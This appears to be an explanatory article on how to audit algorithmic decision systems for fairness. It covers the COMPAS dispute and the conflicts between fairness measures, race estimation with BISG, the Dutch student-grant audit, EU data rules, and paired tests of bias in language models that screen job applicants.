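Among people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendations. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, about 3% would have received none. Among those who applied for ten, 4% received none, though only 522 people applied for exactly ten. For comparison, the researchers analyzed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company rejected was about what independent decisions would produce.

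The researchers then had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 people with usable results passed at least 52 models. But when the simulation limited people to positions related to those they had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

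Some of this repetition may be justified, because a person unsuited to one job may be unsuited to similar ones, and the researchers could not measure anyone's ability. They could study the question only because pymetrics volunteered its data. Their agreement let the company remove confidential information but not block publication. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from volunteering data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers.

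## Which measure of fairness should an audit use?

The hypothetical lender with groups A and B had a perfectly calibrated score, but it approved fewer people in group B and rejected that group's creditworthy applicants more often. Whether it passes an audit depends on which of these facts the auditor tests. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness measures, but most are variations on four, each of which addresses a different complaint.

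In the formulas below, A is a person's group, X their other inputs, S their score, D the decision (1 if the system flags them as high-risk, 0 if not) and Y the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not). The vertical bar means "among people with", so P(D = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the system flags.

Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, require the probability of selection, P(D = 1 | A = a), to be the same for every group. This measure addresses the complaint that a group gets too few of the loans or jobs. The impact ratio is a version of it. Equal selection rates don't depend on outcomes, so a lender who knew exactly who would default, and lent to everyone else, would still fail this test if default rates differed between groups.

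Equal error rates require every group to have the same false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A = a), and the same false negative rate, P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag. Under this measure, people who would have repaid a loan can complain if lenders refuse reliable borrowers in their group more often than those in other groups.

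Calibration requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score and every group. It addresses the complaint that scores exaggerate one group's risk. For systems that only flag people or don't, the closest equivalent is predictive parity, which requires every group to have the same positive predictive value (PPV), P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a). PPV is the share of flagged people in a group for whom the outcome occurs.

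Counterfactual fairness answers the complaint "I would have got the loan if I were a man." Let D(a′) be the decision that a person would have received if they had belonged to group a′ instead of a. The definition, which Bian and You set out among many others, requires

P(D(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a)

This test requires more than changing the sex recorded in a file. Suppose a lender requires an income of $52,000, and a woman earns $50,000 because pay discrimination costs her $5,000 a year. Changing only her recorded sex makes no difference, but as a man she would have earned $55,000 and got the loan. The lender's rule therefore fails the test even though it doesn't use sex as an input. To apply the test, an auditor needs a causal model of how sex affects every other input, and the result can depend on which model the auditor chooses. The basic definition treats every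 effect of sex on the decision as illegitimate, though other versions let the auditor permit some effects.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, the US news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10, was biased against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters used a public records request to get scores from 2013 and 2014 for people in Broward County, Florida, then matched them with later criminal records. They had two years of follow-up for 7,214 defendants. They counted certain new arrests as reoffending and treated any score of 5 or more as a high-risk flag.

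| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders flagged | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders not flagged | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| PPV: share of flagged people who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

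ProPublica based its case on error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have a high-risk flag as White defendants who did not. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the relevant measure was PPV. A flag was about equally reliable for both groups, so a judge had no reason to interpret it differently for Black and White defendants.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analyzed the same data and found that both sides were factually correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and had similar positive predictive values for both groups, but its error rates differed widely by race at every plausible threshold. Differences in criminal history explained only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants,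 and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This makes the PPVs in the table too high but has little effect on the error rates.

### Why the measures conflict

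Chouldechova showed that the two sides were asking for things that COMPAS could not deliver together. Let p be a group's base rate, and let FPR and FNR be its false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

To see why, we can start with the share p of the group who will reoffend. The tool correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the share of the group that the tool wrongly flags. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share who won't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

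Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for two groups of 1,000 people each.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of them) | 350 | 210 |
| All flags (of which 70% are correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

The tool has the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups, but its false positive rate is more than twice as high in the group with the higher base rate. A developer can equalize the false positive rates only by letting the PPVs or the false negative rates differ. If COMPAS kept the PPVs equal and lowered Black defendants' false positive rate to that of White defendants, it would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, which a court could do by using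 a different threshold for each group.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about scores rather than flags. It involves three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in every group, and people who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in every group. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

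To prove this, let m₁ be the average score of people in a group who have the outcome, and m₀ the average score of everyone else in the group. If scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀. This rearranges to p × (1 − m₁ + m₀) = m₀. If m₁ and m₀ are the same in two groups with different values of p, the equation can hold for both only if m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1, which is perfect prediction.

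Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to human judges' estimates of risk as much as to software.

### Average outcomes can mislead

When fairness measures conflict, Corbett-Davies and Goel would drop equal error rates because of a problem called inframarginality. They argue that fairness depends on whether everyone faces the same standard, and that the evidence for this comes from people at the margin, close to the decision threshold. Error rates and average outcomes also depend on people far from the threshold.

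Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 20%. Among the people it approves from group A, half have a 5% risk and half have a 15% risk, so 10% default overall. Among those it approves from group B, half have a 10% risk and half have a 15% risk, so 12.5% default. An auditor who compared these default rates might conclude that the lender was more lenient with group B, although it applied the same threshold to both groups.

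Now suppose the lender starts rejecting anyone in group B with a risk above 12%. Only the people with a 10% risk remain in that group, so the default rates are 10% in both groups and the auditor finds nothing wrong. But 100 people in group B have lost loans that equally risky people in group A still get.

The remedy is to compare people at the threshold. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) states the condition that E(Y | S = t, A = a) is the same for every group, where t is the threshold. In the example, the riskiest people the lender approves have a 15% risk in group A and a 10% risk in group B, so the lender holds group B to a stricter standard. The comparison requires accurate outcome data and enough people near the threshold. The fintech loan study dealt with the same problem by comparing the lender's returns instead of default rates.

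### Do error rates matter?

Corbett-Davies and Goel apply this argument to Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were rearrested for violent offenses. They say that when base rates differ this much, an accurate tool with a single threshold will produce different false positive rates, and that the gap reflects the two groups' risks more than the quality of the decisions.

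Closing the gap also has drawbacks. Suppose society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a risk threshold of 25%. The best way to equalize false positive rates would be to detain White defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (One sentence in the paper swaps these numbers, but that would widen the gap.) A court would then detain some White defendants while releasing Black defendants who posed a higher risk. If most victims of violent crime live in the same community as the offender, Black communities would suffer much of the harm from the extra releases.

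A false positive rate can improve for bad reasons. If a court wrongly detains 100 of 400 people who would not have reoffended, the rate is 25%. If the police then arrest another 100 harmless people and the court releases them all, the rate falls to 20%, although nobody is better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel also found that they could equalize the groups' false positive rates in Broward County by making the predictions for Black defendants barely better than guessing.

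These are good reasons not to force error rates to be equal, but there are several arguments against auditors ignoring error rates. One is that the base rates may be wrong, because they come from arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so uneven policing could account for part of the difference in base rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this point, though the problem is probably smaller for violent offenses.

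Another reply is that wrongly flagged people are harmed, whatever the cause of the gap. If everyone flagged got a sentence 24 months longer, at COMPAS's error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve on average about five months more than White defendants who would not. Using a single threshold also means assuming that a mistake harms everyone equally. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, Long also thinks that thresholds should differ if errors harm one group more.

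Calibration has weaknesses of its own, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out. Suppose half the applicants in a neighborhood have a 5% risk of default and half have a 45% risk. A bank that looks only at zip codes will give them all a score of 25%, which is perfectly calibrated, and reject them all. If it had looked at their incomes and credit histories, it would have approved the safer half. A bank in a segregated city could score applicants by zip code alone, turn away most Black applicants, and still pass a calibration test.

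### People, coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and argues that of eleven proposed statistical criteria, only calibration could be necessary for fairness. He imagines giving people coins weighted to different degrees, each labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and randomly assigning the people to two rooms. An algorithm uses the chance on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The algorithm doesn't use room assignments, and no other method could predict better.

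| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PPV | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

The algorithm seems perfectly fair, but it fails every criterion except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. It fails them because the coins in room B are harder to predict. Hedden concludes that a criterion is not a requirement of fairness if a perfectly fair algorithm can fail it.

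Some critics object that real groups are not like rooms, because discrimination can affect people's incomes, records and behavior, while being in a particular room doesn't affect anyone's coin. The coins also have accurate labels. The Stanford entry describes an argument by David Grant that disadvantaged people who would repay a loan often have trouble proving it, because they live in poor neighborhoods or lack other features that predict repayment. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve its accuracy for that group without making it unreasonably worse for others.

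Other critics question whether calibration deserves its special status. *Is calibration a fairness requirement* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) gives examples where violating calibration is discriminatory and others where it isn't. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) challenges the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score that is calibrated by race may be miscalibrated for people of a certain age or from a certain town. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

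Hedden accepts that the coin example is unrealistic and that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, even if they are not unfair in themselves. Auditors look for evidence, so they still have plenty of reason to measure these rates. Narayanan (2025), who is on the other side of the debate, reaches a similar position in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error*. He considers equal error rates a meaningful measure, but says that all such measures are at best diagnostic and that developers should never treat them as constraints to satisfy.

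Hedden also notes that calibration and exclusion can conflict. If the coins had no labels, and every coin in room A had a 10% chance of heads while every coin in room B had a 30% chance, a calibrated score would have to depend on the room. Hedden is inclined to give up exclusion in such a case.

### Black women and other small groups

Hu's point matters for audits because a system can pass separate tests for race and sex and still give inaccurate scores to Black women. Suppose 400 people each receive a score of 30%.

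| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20 of 100 reoffend | 40 of 100 reoffend | 30% |
| White | 40 of 100 reoffend | 20 of 100 reoffend | 30% |
| Both races | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The score is perfectly calibrated for each race and each sex, but it overstates Black women's risk by 10 points. An auditor will find this error only by testing combinations of attributes, but Bian and You note that most measures were designed for a single attribute.

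One response is multicalibration, which trains a model to be approximately calibrated for a long list of overlapping groups. The developer chooses the list, which might include every combination of race, sex and age band. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that statistical tools can't establish any one person's true risk, but can efficiently reduce the reference class problem when a model makes predictions about many people.

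The main obstacle is a shortage of data. Two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, and some will contain very few people. ProPublica's data had so few Native American defendants that their odds of being flagged, adjusted for other factors, could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.9 to 18 times those of White defendants.

Another measure, subgroup fairness, multiplies the gap in a group's false positive rate by the group's share of the population. Suppose creditworthy Black women make up 2% of all applicants and their false positive rate is 20 points above average. The result, 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, would pass a limit of 0.005. This weighting prevents false alarms from tiny samples, but it also lets large gaps pass when they affect few people. For a group that an auditor has particular reason to worry about, it is better to report the gap itself, with its margin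 of error, and to collect more data if the margin is too wide.

### Matching the measure to the decision

Which error rate matters depends on what happens to the people the system flags. If a flag leads to detention, a fraud investigation or the refusal of a loan, the system harms people it flags wrongly, so the auditor should compare false positive rates. Amsterdam faced this kind of choice with a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The auditor should compare false negative rates if a flag leads to extra medical care or job training, because the people harmed are those the system misses. If Broward County had used COMPAS to offer people help, the same error rates would have put White defendants at a disadvantage.

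In either case, the auditor should also check calibration, using a model with enough relevant inputs that it can't pass by giving safe and risky people the same score. If the score is calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, a gap in error rates may come from differences in base rates alone. The auditor should then ask whether those base rates are accurate, whether better data would reduce errors in the group that suffers most from them, and whether a mistake harms that group more.

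If a hospital has 300 places for 1,000 patients who need them, at least 70% of those patients will miss out however good the model is. A high false negative rate therefore doesn't show that the model is bad, though a large difference in that rate between groups may still be a sign of unfairness. The most useful comparison is between the last patients admitted from each group, who should be about equally sick. When approving one person doesn't require rejecting another, as with most loans, the auditor can also question the threshold itself.

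All of this assumes that the target is reliable. Calibration, PPV and error rates all compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so a biased record can make a biased model look fair, as it did when the hospital algorithm accurately predicted cost. Selection rates don't depend on recorded outcomes, so they are a better first check when the target is doubtful or when nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed, as is usual in hiring. A gap in selection rates can't show whether the groups really differ, so the auditor still needs a second source of data on the outcome.

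Narayanan adds that bias audits of hiring tools have tended to neglect whether the tools predict job performance at all. A tool that flagged half of all applicants at random would have the same selection and error rates for every group.

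## How can disparities be measured when the attribute was never recorded?

An auditor can't compare selection rates, error rates or calibration between groups without knowing who belongs to which group. A company that has never asked about race can leave it out of a model, but can't check whether the model still produces racial disparities. Many US lenders are in this position because they must record applicants' race for mortgages but generally may not ask about it for other loans, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*.

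There are good reasons not to record protected attributes. A record of someone's religion or ethnicity can leak, or an employee with access to it can use it to discriminate. People may also not want to share this information. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of job applicants who don't reveal their gender because they fear discrimination in a field dominated by the other sex.

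### Estimating race from a name and an address

The usual workaround in the United States is to estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census data on the racial mix of people with each surname and on where each racial group lives:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′)

Here r is a race, s is a surname and g is a neighborhood. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who are of race r, and P(g | r) is the share of people of race r who live in that neighborhood. The denominator sums the numerator over all races, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

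Suppose that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and that 0.03% of all Black people live in her neighborhood, compared with 0.01% of all White people. A Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live there, so the probability that she is Black is (0.5 × 3) / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%. The probability can be this high even if the neighborhood has more White residents than Black ones. If the country has five times as many White people as Black people, for example, the neighborhood has three Black residents for every five White ones.

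A variant called BIFSG also uses first names. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people, the odds rise from 3:1 to 6:1, and the probability rises to 86%.

Regulators have relied on these estimates in major cases. In 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million over discriminatory loan pricing. Republican staff of a congressional committee later called the Bureau's approach "junk science".

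BISG assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives live near each other. Suppose a large White family with the applicant's surname has settled in her neighborhood, so that White people with that name are three times as likely to live there as other White people. The true probability is then 50%, but BISG still gives 75%.

### How errors get into an audit

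The simplest way to use the estimates is to assign each person to their most likely group. Wrong labels mix the groups, which can make a real gap look smaller than it is.

Suppose a lender approves 80% of its 8,000 White applicants and 60% of its 2,000 Black applicants. The auditor's method labels 800 of the White applicants as Black and 800 of the Black applicants as White, and these errors are unrelated to who gets a loan.

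| Label | Who is in the group | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7,200 White, 800 Black | 5,760 + 480 | 78% |
| Black | 800 White, 1,200 Black | 640 + 720 | 68% |

Although the labels are right for 84% of applicants, the measured gap is 10 points instead of the true 20. The errors distort the smaller group's rate more, because the same number of wrong labels makes up a larger share of that group.

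Labeling errors can also create a false gap if they are related to income or place. Suppose a lender has 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants, and half of each group has a high income. It approves 90% of high-income applicants and 50% of low-income applicants, whatever their race, so both groups have an approval rate of 70%. But some low-income White applicants live in mostly Black neighborhoods, and some high-income Black applicants live in mostly White ones. If the method mislabels 200 of each, 70% of the applicants labeled Black have low incomes, compared with 30% of those labeled White. The auditor then finds a false gap of 16 points, with approval rates of 62% for applicants labeled Black and 78% for those labeled White.

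An auditor can avoid all-or-nothing labels by counting someone with a 75% probability of being Black as three-quarters of a Black applicant and a quarter of a White one. But this gives the wrong answer if Black and White people with the same surname and neighborhood have different outcomes. Xin and colleagues describe a correction called BIRDiE, which assumes that surnames have no link to the outcome after accounting for race, location and other recorded factors. A lender who reacted to the names themselves would violate that assumption.

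### A test on 1.85 million voters

To see how such errors affect a real audit method, Xin and colleagues used voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their own race. They took 1,851,858 voters in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters and estimated each person's race with BIFSG. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and sex. The premiums were for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so they were not what these voters paid.

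The method labeled 81% of voters correctly. Of the voters it labeled Black, 74% were Black, and it labeled 32% of all Black voters as White.

The researchers used regression to compare each group's premiums with those of White voters, first using self-reported race and then the estimated labels. They also calculated what the gaps would be if the labels' only effect were to mix the groups together.

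| Group | Extra premium per month, self-reported race | If labels only mixed the groups | Extra premium per month, estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The estimated labels overstated the gap for Black voters by 29%, although mixing alone would have cut it by about a third. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap was still too large, at $2.27 compared with $1.74 using self-reported race.

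The likely reason is that both the premiums and the labeling errors depended on where people lived. BIFSG tends to assign people to the most common group in their area. A White voter in a mostly Black ZIP code, where premiums tended to be higher, was therefore more likely to be mislabeled as Black.

This dataset is especially prone to that error because its premiums varied only by place, age and sex. Real premiums also depend on driving records, so the overstatement might be smaller in practice. But earlier studies of real loans found errors in both directions, so an auditor can't assume that using estimated race gives a conservative estimate of the disparity. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such tests as diagnostic tools rather than definitive measures of discrimination.

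### Setting limits on the gap

An auditor can calculate the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data instead of reporting one uncertain number. Suppose a lender has two sets of 1,000 applicants, and everyone in a set has the same estimated probability of being Black. The lender approves 500 people in set 1 and 800 in set 2.

If 95% of set 1 is Black, it has only 50 White applicants, so at least 450 of its 500 approvals went to Black applicants. If 5% of set 2 is Black, between 0 and 50 of its approvals went to Black applicants. The lender therefore approved between 450 and 550 of the 1,000 Black applicants, or 45% to 55%. The other approvals went to White applicants, so their approval rate was between 75% and 85%. The gap is between 20 and 40 points, and the auditor can be sure that Black applicants had the lower rate.

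Less certain estimates can make the limits too wide to be useful. If the sets were 75% and 25% Black, the gap could be anything from 70 points against Black applicants to 20 points in their favor.

If a share p of a set belongs to a group and the lender approves a share q of the set, the share that is both in the group and approved is between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). The auditor adds up these limits over all the sets.

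Further assumptions can narrow the range. The range in the tax audit study came from limits of this general kind. But if BISG's probabilities give the wrong racial mix for a set, the true gap may fall outside the range.

### Testing without holding the data

Better data would avoid the guesswork, and there are several ways to get it without giving a company a list of its customers' races.

| Method | Who learns a person's group | Main weakness |
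|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-report | The organization, or its testing team | People who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Trusted third party | The third party | Someone must be willing and legally able to do it |
| Linkage to official statistics | The statistics office, which already knows | Returns only totals |
| Encrypted computation | Nobody, if the operators don't cooperate to cheat | People still have to supply the information |

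Asking people about the attribute is the most direct method, and researchers usually judge estimates of it against what people say about themselves. Asking works badly if many people don't answer, as with the pymetrics applicants.

A trusted third party could collect the answers, match them with the company's decisions and return only the test results. Xin and colleagues think this would often be more reliable than estimating race, and cite UK government work on such intermediaries.

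Encrypted computation removes the need to trust one organization with applicants' answers about race. In a simple version, each applicant's device records 1 if she is Black and 0 if she isn't, then splits that number into two random-looking parts. For a 1, it might send 640 to one operator and 361 to another. These add up to 1,001, and the system keeps only the last three digits, which gives 1. Neither operator can learn anything from its own part. The lender tells both operators whom it approved, and each adds up its parts for those people. Adding the two totals and keeping the last three digits gives the number of approved applicants who were Black. The system needs more digits if the count could reach 1,000. The method doesn't protect people in very small groups, since the total for a group of one is that person's answer.

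### The Dutch student grants

The Netherlands used official statistics to investigate a system that had checked students for fraud. From 2012 to 2023, the student finance agency DUO gave higher grants to students who lived away from their parents, and used an algorithm to help decide whose address to check. The algorithm calculated a risk score from 0 to 180 based on a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' home, and staff then chose whom to investigate. DUO did not use students' migration background.

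Journalists suspected that DUO's checks fell mainly on students from migrant families. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that early investigations had to rely on surnames and rough assessments. The consulting firm PwC used postcode-level statistics, but could not establish with certainty that DUO had treated similar cases alike.

DUO then asked the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, to match DUO's records with data on where students and their parents were born. The office returned totals for 1,401 groups, such as university students aged 19 or 20, covering more than 300,000 students. It rounded the numbers to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. The auditors never saw any individual student's background.

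Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyzes these totals. In 2014, 22% of the 248,650 students with the grant had a non-European background, meaning that the student or a parent was born outside Europe. The table compares these students with students of Dutch origin.

| What happened | How many times as likely for students with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| The algorithm rated them high-risk | 2.0 |
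| Staff chose them for a home visit | 6.2 |
| They had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 |
| Staff chose them for a check, among students rated high-risk | 5.5 |
| Staff chose them for a check, among students rated low-risk | 1.8 |

The algorithm was biased because vocational students and those living near their parents got higher scores, and students with a non-European background were more likely to be in both groups. But manual selection added more to the gap than the algorithm did. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but work instructions may have contributed to the gap, for example by excluding student residences from home visits.

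The totals could not show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO had found more misuse among them, but it had also checked them far more, and its random samples were too small to answer the question. An auditor using totals can also compare only the groups the statistics office has prepared.

The government apologized for indirect discrimination in March 2024, before these figures were available. It also announced €61 million in compensation that year, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

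Holstege and colleagues also tested a tool that looks for unequal treatment without data on protected groups. It repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar characteristics to find clusters that the algorithm treats differently. Among 214,599 students, it found one cluster in which the algorithm had rated 50% of students high-risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. An estimated 41% of the students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others.

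The tool's result was therefore broadly right, but this was an easy test. The tool clustered students by the same three characteristics that determined their scores, so it was bound to find something close to the algorithm's own rules. The researchers still needed the official totals to learn that the cluster contained many students from migrant families. They recommend the tool as a starting point for human experts and say it can't establish illegal discrimination by itself.

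### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organizations from processing "special categories" of personal data, including data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and gender are not special categories, so a company can test for bias by either one under the ordinary rules for personal data.

The ban also applies to estimates of ethnicity. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that an estimate of someone's ethnicity is sensitive data even if it is wrong. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a surname or postcode can also become sensitive data when a company uses it to infer ethnicity.

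Article 10(5) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, created an exception for providers, the companies that develop AI systems. They could use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in employment, education and essential services. The exception did not cover providers of other AI systems or deployers, such as the employers and public agencies that use these systems.

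The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on July 27, 2026. It deleted Article 10(5) and added Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation's stated reasons are that deployers can also cause bias and that systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that assess applications for public permits, can also harm people.

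Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective enough.
- The organization limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
- No other parties receive the data or have access to it.
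- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities asked that sensitive data still be used only when strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, its members also added this safeguard, and the final text includes it. Article 4a does not require the newly covered organizations to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, and Article 4a lets them start using sensitive data to do so before that duty applies.

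The conditions make some kinds of audit difficult. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a company from giving the data to an independent auditor or a trusted third party under this exception, though it is less clear whether the ban covers an auditor working under the company's instructions. A company that deletes the data after correcting a bias may have to collect it again to check whether the bias has returned. And if totals from a statistics office would be enough, as they largely were in the Dutch case, the company may not be allowed to use individual records.

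The rules may change again. On October 21, 2026, EU member states settled their position on a separate "data omnibus," which is not yet law but would make it easier to train AI on personal data (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

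## What changes when a language model makes the assessment?

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. An employer can give it a résumé, a letter or an interview transcript and ask for a score. These documents have no column for the applicant's sex that could be deleted. Auditors of language models often get around missing demographic data by inventing applicants and choosing each one's race and sex.

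The employer may not have chosen a target either. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that ordinary hiring software learns from ratings of earlier candidates, but a language model can rate people from written instructions alone. Its standard for a good teacher comes from its general training, which outside auditors usually can't inspect.

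### What redaction leaves behind

The closest equivalent to exclusion is redaction, which means removing names, pronouns and other identifying details before the model reads the text. This is hard to do completely. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) tested an already deployed résumé sorter on 300 résumés. The tool removed every email address but only 87.9% of phone numbers. A middle initial, as in "Ada K. Lovelace", stopped it from detecting the name at all. After a fix, it removed 96.6% of surnames.

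Removing names from a résumé leaves other clues to gender and race. The résumé may mention a women's college, a society for Black engineers or a career gap for maternity leave. In German, many job titles have masculine and feminine forms, so a redactor would have to change ordinary nouns too. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) points out that most research has focused on English, where grammatical gender matters much less.

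In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured how much such clues reveal in Singapore. They produced 100 résumés without names, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women of four ethnic groups. Language models identified both ethnicity and gender with scores above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity, but for gender, one model scored 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added and 0.98 with all four kinds of clue.

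Across 18 models, résumés with clues suggesting a Chinese or White man tended to rank highest, and those with clues suggesting a Malay or Indian woman tended to rank lowest. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical clues, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less about ethnicity and gender. Some of the clues could also be relevant to a job.

Gaebler and colleagues found similar leaks in 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges, but a simple model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left. Redaction also changed little in the impact ratios of the scores that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, gave the applicants.

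### How a paired test works

A paired test measures whether a signal of group membership changes a model's assessment. Researchers first used the method on human employers, by sending them fictitious applications. To test a language model, an auditor can follow these steps:

1. Take a real or invented application.
2. Make copies that differ only in the signal, such as the name.
3. Ask the model to state each applicant's race and sex, to check that the signal works.
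4. Give the model each copy separately, with the same instructions, and record its score or decision.
5. Repeat this with many applications and many names.
6. Average the differences within pairs and calculate a margin of error.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications. The applications in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5 advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs, only the Black-named candidate in 443, and both or neither in the rest. Its advancement rate was therefore 2.1 percentage points higher for White-named candidates, or (953 − 443) / 24,024.

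McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this, using only the pairs with different decisions. If b and c are the two counts, then

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Values above 3.84 are statistically significant, so this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each job ad appeared in four pairs, so the pairs were not fully independent. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly resampled whole job ads, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points.

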